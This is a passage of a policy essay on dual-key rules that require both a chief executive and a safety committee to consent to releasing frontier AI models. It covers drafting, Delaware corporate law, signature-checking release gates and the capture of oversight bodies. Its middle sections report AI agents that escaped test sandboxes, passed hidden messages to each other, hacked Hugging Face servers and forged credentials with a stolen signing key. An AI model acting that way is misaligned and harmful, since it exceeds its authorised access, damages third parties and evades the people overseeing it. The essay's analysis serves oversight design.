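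Two people can also check the same step and both miss a mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were present when nurses double-checked, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise the error. Paperwork doesn't reveal such failures, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't mean the check was independent.

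A safety committee decides on far fewer cases than a nurse on a busy ward, can take days over each and need not interrupt another task. But if it mainly reads a summary that the company wrote, it is doing a primed check. The Sydney figures fit a second check that adds nothing better than one that makes matters worse, though they are uncertain enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. For a release rule, 65% is therefore probably too pessimistic for both key holders, but it would be unwise to assume that they don't relax at all.

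### Whether two signatures hide responsibility

Alexander Hamilton made a much older argument against divided decisions in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He wanted a single president who would not need the agreement of a second president or a council. He wrote that shared executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When something goes wrong, each person can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to punish or remove. Hamilton also feared that disagreement at the top would slow urgent action and split the government into factions.

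Rosenbacke and colleagues want one identifiable decision-maker for much the same reason. Divided responsibility also makes shirking worse, because if neither key holder expects to be blamed for a bad release, both have less reason to check carefully.

Hamilton's argument is strongest when people make a joint decision in private and nobody knows who wanted what. A dual-key rule can require two separate decisions, each with written reasons. The chief executive is then responsible for proposing the release and for the company's tests, and the committee is responsible for judging the evidence good enough. If the committee overlooks a missing test, it is still responsible for that mistake even though the chief executive also signed.

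Hamilton also distinguished between making laws and carrying them out. He argued that differences of opinion in a legislature often encourage careful thought and restrain the majority, whereas an executive needs speed. Releasing a powerful model for the first time seems closer to making a law, since the company chooses what risk other people will face and usually has time to think. Withdrawing a model that is causing harm is more like executive action, where Hamilton's case for a single decision-maker is much stronger, and this fits a rule that one party's decision is enough to stop a model.

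Requiring a second consent still has some drawback, because a chief executive with no committee to point to may feel more personally responsible and take more care. In the example, though, a chief executive deciding without the committee would have to cut a from 40% to 8% to match the pair, which seems a lot to expect from accountability alone.

### Whether one company's caution helps less careful rivals

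Another objection draws on Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument concerns pauses in development, but a slow or strict release committee could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Customers who can't get a safe model from a careful company may buy a less safe one elsewhere.

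In the model, this raises B, the loss from wrongly blocking a safe release. It can also reduce the benefit of blocking a dangerous one. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous AI and cause the same harm, each refusal prevents only half as much harm on average, and the break-even ratio doubles from about 3.1 to 6.3.

A dual-key rule makes a company a hierarchy, in which both parties must consent to a release, but the industry remains a polyarchy, in which any one company can release a model. One company's rule therefore reduces the risk much less than an industry-wide rule would. Suppose three companies each develop a similar dangerous model and make their mistakes independently. If each chief executive decides alone, the chance that at least one company releases its model is about 87%. That chance falls to 80% if one company adopts a dual-key rule and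 to 52% if all three do.

Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. It thinks third parties should govern all the leading developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate. It also makes promises that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The objection is therefore weakest when a company has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful, though the company may find it hard to tell whether either is true.

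If the committee's members followed the tests as the company ran them, a second consent might delay a release by only a few days, rather than by weeks like the delay Amodei announced for training. The committee could also refuse a public release but let staff use the model for safety research, which would preserve some of the work that Anthropic fears a cautious company would lose.

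## Writing the rule and making it binding

Drafting starts with a list of the decisions that need both consents. The rule has to treat public launch and staff use as separate decisions, or the committee can't refuse a launch while letting staff keep using the model. The drafter then has to settle who decides whether a model falls under the rule, what counts as valid consent, what happens in an emergency, and who could later repeal or bypass the rule.

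### Which decisions need both consents

The rule's drafters will probably list public launches and the publication of weights among the actions that need consent, but they could more easily forget staff use and changes to a model that customers already have. Connecting an existing model to new tools can create dangers that no one assessed at launch. Removing a filter that blocks questions about pathogens gives customers a dangerous capability even though the weights are the same.

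The launch of ChatGPT shows how a rule about new models can miss a new product. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, developers could already use closely related models. Yet former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis, who now works for one of Elon Musk's companies, was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A rule covering each release to a new group of users would have applied to the launch.

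Testing is the hardest item to draft. Companies run many tests, and the committee needs the results, but a test can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The model mainly responsible would never have come up for public release, because the company built it for internal research, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

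In May, during training, agents in separate sandboxes started leaving each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software packages, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not recognize its significance. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

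On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed the tests within days. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using previously unreported software flaws and login credentials they had found online. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests.

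OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. It also wasn't running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

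Requiring a second consent before the tests might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and didn't know about the flaws, so a committee would probably have approved the request as routine. The restart in July was a better opportunity, because the company knew by then that agents had overloaded a shared service, and someone outside the team could have asked what they were doing there. Restarting a test after a serious incident therefore belongs on the list too.

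Instead of approving each test separately, the key holders could approve a written test plan. It might require that the sandbox have no route to the internet, that monitors be running and that a named person be able to stop the test. Staff could run any test that met these conditions, but would need both consents to depart from them. Under such a plan, the July tests could not have gone ahead without the monitors.

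| Decision | When both must consent |
|---|---|
| Public release | Before each new version and each new group of users |
| Publishing weights | Before publication, on stronger evidence, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Staff use | Before anyone outside the research team uses the model |
| Wider access | Before adding a group of customers or connecting new tools |
| Weaker safeguards | Before removing or relaxing any protection named in the last consent |
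| Risky testing | When approving the test plan, departing from it or restarting after an incident |

### Who decides whether the rule applies

The easiest way around the list is to say that a particular model isn't covered. Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review models before release, show two ways this can happen.

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that, from what he had heard, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The test gave members of the public access to an unreleased model, though a small trial in one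 country may not have seemed like a release to the people running it. The rule therefore needs to cover tests on the public, and a company that shares its weights with a partner needs the partner to accept the same rule.

The other dispute concerned legal advice. In a deposition played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was asked about a new model that had skipped review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati said no. The article includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI to this claim.

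Musk's lawyer, probably referring to the same episode, accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had been asked to assume these facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true. Murati's testimony carries more weight because she was describing a conversation she had taken part in. She also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so her testimony wasn't simply an attack on him.

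Whoever was right, the dispute could arise only because one person's account of the lawyers' advice was enough for an exemption. A dual-key rule can avoid this by making an exemption valid only if the committee grants it in writing. If the company's lawyers think the rule does not apply, they should send their advice directly to the committee.

Published danger thresholds also leave room for argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In hacking, one sign of this level is the ability to plan and carry out a wholly new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After the Hugging Face break-in, some experts thought OpenAI's models might already have done this, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company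 has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). If the committee's vote depends on such a threshold, managers who decide whether a model has crossed it can also control whether the committee gets to vote.

The safest default is for the rule to cover every model until the committee exempts it. To keep the workload manageable, the committee can exempt whole classes of minor change in advance, such as a formatting fix or a cheaper version that scores no higher on any dangerous-capability test. It can then check a random sample of the changes staff put in those classes. If staff classify 200 changes as minor in a year and get 10 of them wrong, a random check of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one mistake.

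### What counts as consent

A useful consent names one version of the model, its safeguards and the people who may use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", and the argument may no longer hold if that context changes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. A committee that approved "the model" without naming these protections could end up approving a far more dangerous system.

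The two key holders may approve different things. The chief executive might consent to a launch for all customers, while the committee consents to access for 500 named researchers. Let P be everything the chief executive has approved and Q everything the committee has approved, including the version, safeguards, users and dates. The company may do only what is in both:

P ∩ Q

Here, that means access for the 500 researchers. If the chief executive's consent runs until June and the committee's until March, access ends in March unless the committee renews it. The committee can also attach conditions this way without a separate procedure, since anything that breaks a condition falls outside Q.

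Each key holder should write down a provisional decision to approve or refuse the release, with reasons, before reading the other's. The reasons should identify the evidence that mattered most and any result that would reverse the decision. The two can then compare drafts, and either may change their decision. The company should keep the first drafts so that a later reviewer can see whether the committee reached its own view or adopted the chief executive's.

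Consent should also expire, because the evidence behind it becomes outdated. People find new ways around safeguards, and outside developers build tools that let an existing model do more. Six months might suit a powerful model available to the public, with a shorter period for one whose risks are poorly understood. An expiry date doesn't help once a company has published the weights, which is another reason to ask for stronger evidence before publishing them.

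If the committee missed a renewal because two members were ill, consent would expire and the company might have to cut off millions of customers overnight. To avoid this, existing users could keep using the model for a short, fixed period after consent lapses, during which the company may not add users or tools or weaken a safeguard. Both key holders would have to agree to that period in their original consent. This is better than renewing consent automatically when the committee doesn't respond, which would reward managers who sent the evidence late.

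### Emergency stops and urgent fixes

Either the chief executive or the safety committee should be able to order a stop alone. The 35-second stopping system in OpenAI's *Control Room* covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and the models also stop if Control Room goes down.

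A safety committee that needs six hours to gather a quorum will take six hours to stop anything, however fast the switch is. The committee should therefore authorise each member, or an expert on call, to order a stop alone, and the full committee should review the order afterwards. The chief executive needs a deputy with the same power.

People also hesitate to stop expensive work when the evidence is unclear, and the advice of June 27 shows the danger. OpenAI now expects staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, and a responder who pauses a harmless job has followed the procedure. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. 日本時事新聞 reported that a training job now halts automatically if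 monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

Control Room covers research, where a false alarm mostly wastes time and computing power. Stopping a public product could interrupt a hospital's record-keeping or a bank's fraud checks. The company can reduce this harm by keeping an older, approved version ready to take over. If that isn't possible, the person ordering the stop could turn off only the dangerous function, such as the model's ability to run code. Restarting the stopped version or function would require both key holders' consent, even if the one who ordered the stop came to regret it.

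Safety fixes also need a faster approval process. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a public model give instructions for a nerve agent. Engineers can block the phrase in minutes, but waiting for two formal consents would leave the model dangerous for longer. Either the chief executive or the committee should be able to approve such a fix alone, with both ratifying it within, say, seven days.

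The fast path should cover only changes that restrict what a model does or who can use it. Without that limit, a company could launch a more capable model and call it a fix because it also corrected a fault. A retrained model should go through the normal process, since retraining can remove one problem and introduce another. The company can restrict or withdraw the existing model while it waits for approval.

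If the key holders don't ratify a fix, reversing it would bring back the original danger, so the rule should suspend the affected function until they agree on a solution.

### Who could undo the rule

Even a well-written rule offers little protection if the chief executive can repeal it just before a release. The main legal forms the rule can take differ in who can change them and who can challenge a breach. The table describes the usual position for a corporation in Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated.

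| Form | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Management, or the board if the board adopted it | Usually only management or the board |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors at a later meeting | The board |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and the board if the charter allows | Directors or stockholders, in court |
| Charter | The board and stockholders together, plus any class of shares with a veto | Directors or stockholders, in court |
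| Contract | The parties to it, acting together | Any party to it |
| Commitment to a regulator | The company, with the regulator's agreement | The regulator |

A policy can gain legal force if a law requires the company to follow it. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, but it applies that framework to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Its broader Preparedness Framework, which covers models the company uses internally, is a voluntary commitment, as Fortune noted, and is therefore harder to enforce.

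SB 53 has already given outsiders a legal basis for accusing an AI company. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, and may have broken the law. The allegation is unproven, but breaking a voluntary promise would not have raised this kind of legal question.

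A commitment to a regulator is harder for a company to abandon, though it works best when the promise is precise. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the company to appoint, within a year, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Anyone could check whether the company had met that requirement. But OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, which determines how far its safety committee's authority extends. The definition is partly in a contract and a written consent by the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both. The group also wants the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a sale of shares to the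 public.

### What Delaware law allows

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's "business and affairs" under the direction of its board, except where the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A board can always choose to follow a safety committee's advice, but a binding veto is legally awkward because it takes a decision away from the directors. The problem is greatest if the committee includes outside experts, because Delaware law requires a board committee that exercises the board's powers to consist of directors.

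A dispute over the investment bank Moelis & Company tested how far a contract can limit a board. When the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that gave its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most company decisions. In March 2023, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, a pension fund that owned shares sued, arguing that the agreement unlawfully restricted the board. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held the challenged provisions void, though the company could have put such limits in its charter.

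Delaware's legislature responded within months, passing an amendment on June 20, 2024. The governor signed it on July 17, according to Winston & Strawn's *Delaware Passes Controversial Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*. The Delaware General Assembly cited the Moelis ruling in its official summary of the bill. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the new section 122(18) lets a company make certain contracts with its current or future stockholders despite section 141(a). In such a contract, the company can agree not to take a specified action unless one or more "persons or bodies" consent. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2024) told its clients that a company no longer has to put this requirement in its charter.

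A safety committee could be one of these "bodies", but the company must still make the contract with a stockholder. An independent trust could hold a single share and sign an agreement that bars the company from releasing a model without the committee's consent. The company must receive something in return, and the board sets the minimum.

The choice of stockholder matters because the parties to a contract can normally agree to cancel it. An investor who wanted a quick launch might waive the committee's veto when it was most needed. The trust's rules should therefore forbid it to waive or amend the agreement without the committee's approval, and should give it enough money to go to court. It would need to do so before a launch, because damages could not recall published weights.

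The amendment, as adopted by the Delaware General Assembly, makes such a contract unenforceable against the company to the extent that it conflicts with the charter, or with a rule of Delaware law that a charter provision could not override. A company can also give up this contracting power in its charter, as Mondaq's *Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law Offer Statutory Guidance Regarding Stockholder Agreements* explains. Anyone judging a contractual veto therefore has to read the charter too. Directors still owe duties of care and loyalty when they sign or carry out the contract.

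In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling. It held that the provisions were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone successfully challenged them, and that the pension fund had sued too late. The fund's claim dated from 2014, and the comparable time limit was three years, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure, Not Policy* notes that the court left open whether the provisions violated section 141(a), although the 2024 amendment makes stockholder agreements safer to use.

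A veto over model releases is much narrower than Ken Moelis's rights over most company decisions, though a critic could reply that releasing models is nearly the whole business of an AI company. The charter is the safer place for the veto, because section 141(a) expressly allows exceptions there and a contract cannot override the charter. A founder with enough votes could still help the board remove it. The company can guard against this by giving an independent trust a special share whose holder must approve any change to the provision.

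The charter could establish the two consents and the committee's authority over exemptions, and leave the rest to a policy that the committee must approve. Test methods and danger thresholds change too often to put each change to a stockholder vote.

The wording should bind "the Company", not just the chief executive. If a rule bars only the chief executive from releasing a model without the committee's consent, the board could order the release itself.

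### Locks that check both signatures

Even a charter doesn't physically stop an engineer from launching a model. The company can add a release gate to its serving system, the software that loads models onto its computers and sends their answers to users. The gate would work like this:

1. Staff prepare a release record containing the digital fingerprint of the weights, the safeguard settings, the permitted users and the expiry date.
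2. The chief executive and the committee each have their own staff check the record against what they approved, and then sign it.
3. Before loading the model, the gate checks both signatures and compares the record with the actual weights and settings. It refuses to load the model if anything differs.
4. It repeats the check at regular intervals, so that a model stops when a consent expires or either key holder withdraws it.

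A release gate that requires one key from the chief executive and one from the safety committee uses multi-signature authorization. It catches an engineer's unauthorized change as well as an accidental mix-up between two model versions. But the people who administer the gate could defeat it by deleting the check, adding their own key to the list of accepted keys, or copying the weights to a computer without a gate.

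Changing the gate's software or its list of keys should require signatures from both sides. The company can also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to machines whose security chips prove they are running the approved software. A copy of the weights on an ordinary computer would then be useless. The team that manages the decryption keys and security chips should not report to the person responsible for launches.

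The Hugging Face incident shows why the signing keys should be out of the models' reach. On July 13, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key of the company's package service and used it to forge administrator credentials. They later gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, Axios reported. If the company had kept both release keys on the same network, a model might have signed its own release. Each key holder should keep their key on a separate hardware device and approve each signature in person.

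The company can allow an emergency override for repairs, for example when a faulty update locks everyone out, but using it should alert the committee immediately and leave a record that administrators can't delete. The override should not be able to load a model that lacks both signatures. Engineers should know in advance that using it for a launch breaks the rule, even if the chief executive orders it, and whom on the committee to call if that happens.

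The designer also has to decide what happens if the gate fails. New launches should wait. For models already in use, an immediate shutdown is the most cautious choice, and Control Room works that way for research. A public service might keep running for an hour on its last valid check while engineers repair the gate, as long as the separate emergency stop still works.

A gate covers only the computers the company installs it on. A partner that runs the model in its own data centres needs the same gate. Once the weights are public, anyone can run them without a gate.

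### A model clause

The following clause would suit a charter or a stockholder contract. A separate document would set out how the company appoints the committee and how its members vote.

> The Company shall obtain written consent from both the Chief Executive and the Safety Committee before it gives any new group of users access to a Model, publishes its weights, weakens its safeguards or tests it outside a plan they have both approved. A Model is any AI model that the Committee has not exempted in writing. Each consent must specify the version, safeguards and permitted users, give reasons reached independently, and expire within six months. Silence does not count as consent. Either the Chief Executive or the Committee may halt a Model at once, but restarting it requires both consents. Either may also order a change that only restricts a Model, but the Company shall suspend the affected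 use unless both ratify the change within seven days. The Company's systems shall serve a Model to users only with valid signatures from both. Changing the accepted signing keys requires both consents, and changing this clause requires the Committee's consent.

- "The Company shall not" also binds the board, and anyone else who acts for the company.
- "Any new group of users" includes staff, a partner's customers and people in a small public trial.
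- "Weaken its safeguards" covers a change to a filter or a setting even if the weights stay the same.
- "A jointly approved plan" lets routine tests continue without a vote on each one.
- "Each consented in writing" rules out relying on one key holder's account of what the other said.
- "Has not exempted in writing" means that a model nobody thought to classify is covered.
- "The version, safeguards and permitted users" gives the gate something exact to compare with the model.
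- "Reasons formed separately" requires each key holder to record a view before reading the other's.
- "Expire within six months" sets a maximum, so either key holder can choose a shorter period.
- "Silence is not consent" stops a missed meeting from becoming an approval.
- "Either may halt" should extend to named deputies, whom the separate document can list.
- "Restarting it requires both consents" applies to tests as well as products.
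- "Only restricts a Model" keeps new capabilities off the fast path.
- "Suspend the affected use" avoids bringing back a known danger when the key holders can't agree on a fix.
- "Both valid signatures" ties the legal consent to the technical lock.
- "The accepted signing keys" prevents an administrator from quietly adding a substitute for the committee's key.
- "This clause without the Committee's consent" may need the support of a special share in Delaware, because the board and stockholders normally amend a charter.

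## Capture of one key holder

The model clause leaves the appointment of the safety committee to a separate document. A chief executive who controls appointments could comply fully with the clause and still, in effect, decide every release alone.

One test for capture is whether one side could obtain the other's consent without persuading it, meaning without offering evidence, arguments or stronger safeguards that might also convince an impartial reviewer. A chief executive who responds to a refusal with a new round of tests is persuading the committee, but one who can replace two members before the next meeting does not need to persuade it. This power counts as capture even if no one has used it, much as the Air Force reports a violation when a lone person had the chance to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they did.

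No committee is completely independent, since someone has to choose its members and pay for its work. It therefore helps to ask how long a chief executive would need to secure the committee's consent, and who would find out. For example, if replacing members requires a public vote and three months' notice, doing so would do little to help a chief executive who wants to launch next week.

Capturing the committee usually does more damage than capturing the chief executive. In the earlier invented example, the share of dangerous models released rises from 21.8% to 32% if the chief executive always consents, and to 49% if the committee always does.

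### Appointing, renewing and removing members

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, studied whether directors who join under a chief executive supervise that person less strictly. At American companies in the S&P 1500 between 1996 and 2010, an average of just under half the directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with a higher fraction of these directors were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and they paid the chief executive more without tying the pay more closely to performance. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted strict supervision better than the usual count of all independent directors.

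These are correlations. A board that is happy with its chief executive may recruit like-minded directors and also see no reason to dismiss anyone, so the recruitment need not have caused the leniency. The outcomes were also pay, dismissal and investment, which are quite different from judging whether a model is safe. We can't tell from the study how many fewer releases a committee would refuse if the chief executive chose its members. But it is a good reason to check when each member joined and under which chief executive, as well as whether they have business ties to the company.

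The obvious remedy is to have an outside body, such as an independent trust, appoint the committee's members. But outsiders may know too little about AI to choose well, or may have aims of their own. The company can reduce the first problem by letting the chief executive comment on candidates' expertise but not vote on them.

Renewable terms give the appointer influence even over members who were independent when they joined, because a member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single, fairly long term removes that reason, but the committee loses people just as they have learned the job. The terms should also end at different times. If a committee has five members on five-year terms and one term ends each year, someone who gains control of appointments needs three rounds to choose a majority, instead of the one round needed when all five terms end together.

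The rule should also fix the committee's size. If the chief executive could add four members to a committee of five, the new members would need only one existing member's vote for a majority.

Members should lose their seats only for reasons listed in the rule, such as serious misconduct or long absence. A body other than management should decide on removals and publish its reasons. This makes it harder to remove a member who is merely lazy or difficult, which is a real drawback on a committee of five. A company can limit this problem with a yearly review by the appointing trust.

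### Pay, staff and legal advice

The company can influence committee members if it can raise, cut or withhold their pay. It can't do this if it pays a fixed fee in advance to a trust, which then pays the members. Members should also own no shares in the company, for reasons that apply to both key holders, and should agree not to work or consult for it for a year or two after they leave the committee.

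Anthropic already has rules of this kind for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. A safety committee could adopt the same standard, but many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company and own shares in one. The committee would have to persuade them to sell their shares, pay them well in cash or choose from fewer candidates.

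Part-time members depend heavily on the people who prepare their briefing papers. If those people work for the head of product, management can influence the committee's decision without speaking to any member. The committee therefore needs a few technical staff whom it hires and dismisses itself, with a budget fixed for several years. At AI-industry salaries this could cost millions of dollars a year, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models.

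The committee also needs its own lawyer. If a company lawyer says that a release falls outside the committee's authority, few members would feel able to disagree, and that can end the discussion. Separate counsel costs money and makes disputes longer, partly because the committee then has someone to argue its side.

### Control of the evidence and the calendar

A company that chooses what the committee sees, and when, can often get approval even from honest and independent members. It might leave out a failed test, or announce a launch date before the committee decides, so that every further question seems to cost the company money.

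The committee's best response is to wait, as OpenAI's committee has done. Not For Private Gain reports Kolter's testimony that, besides the committee's two formal requests for a delay, there were "many other times" when its requests for information or more data held up a model. Those requests suggest that the members did more than read what management gave them.

The rule can start the review period only when the committee declares the evidence complete, and bar the company from announcing a release date before then. This would make it somewhat harder for the company to plan a launch with its customers. A committee could abuse this provision by never declaring the evidence complete, so it should have to list what is missing within a few days.

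### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading the board's Safety and Security Committee when it was formed in May 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). At that stage the committee made recommendations to the full board.

The committee is much more independent now. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the terms that OpenAI accepted. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

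The main weakness is that OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, Kolter was the only nonprofit director not also on the company's board. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, but nearly all of its directors would be deciding on their own seats. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power over the company's board would be "effectively meaningless". Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who sits on both boards and keeps blocking launches could therefore lose the company seat.

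Paul Christiano has since become the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

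Christiano's published views make him unlikely to approve a release without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

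But the other members could outvote him. If all four members from late 2025 remain, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Under a simple majority vote, those three could outvote both Kolter and Christiano. The remedy would be to require the consent of at least one member who sits only on the nonprofit's board, or to fill a majority of the seats with such people. There are only two such directors, so the first option could delay a release if both were unavailable, and the second would require recruiting more.

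In July 2026, OpenAI also added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. This seems a fairly mild conflict, because a bank that buys AI software would not obviously gain from an unsafe launch. A larger concern is that the company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent.

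Staffing is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its charitable work. All the committee's members were part-time, the nonprofit had no chief executive, and it was unclear whether its board had its own lawyers. The nonprofit may have oversight staff that OpenAI hasn't announced. The company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Employees on loan from the company would help with the workload, but their careers would still depend on the company the committee is supposed to check.

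The attorneys general provide some protection against capture. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the company, and they can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. Management would therefore struggle to weaken the committee's formal powers in secret. The attorneys general would be much less likely to notice if the committee kept its powers but saw only part of the evidence.

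### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer gives the second consent in the ordinary process, and the chief executive could apparently replace an officer who refused. Anthropic does not specify in its policy who appoints or removes the officer, so the arrangement as written fails the capture test.

In practice, the officer has been a senior figure. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Removing a co-founder for refusing to approve a model would be hard to hide from staff or the press. But co-founders usually own a large stake in their company and have worked with its chief executive for years. A co-founder's successor as officer might also be a manager whose departure few people would notice.

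Anthropic staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and at least one board member must receive any that concern the officer. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures would be more likely to expose an officer who broke the rules than one who followed every step but agreed too easily.

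Studies of banks give some reason to think a strong internal officer is worth having. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned closer to what the chief executive did. An experienced and active risk committee on the board also raised the score. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

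A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer may not be the reason the loans are safer. The researchers tried to allow for differences between banks, but they could not assign powerful officers at random. Most of the banks also went through the same crisis, which makes it risky to apply the result to AI companies. The study does suggest that high pay need not weaken a second key holder. An officer who earns almost as much as the chief executive may find it easier to refuse, as long as the chief executive can't take the pay away.

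European banking law offers a fairly simple remedy. Under Article 76 of the directive that requires two people to direct a bank, the head of risk management has direct access to the board in its supervisory role and can't be removed without that board's prior approval. Anthropic could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval to appoint, dismiss or reassign the officer, or to cut the officer's pay, and let the officer speak to the Trust in private before it decides. Replacing an incompetent officer would then take longer. The officer would also still be an employee, with colleagues and probably shares that make refusing consent uncomfortable.

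### Evidence from the company's own models

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write tests, grade results and draft summaries. If a model under review helps produce the evidence about itself, the committee may consent because of something no one at the company wrote or intended.

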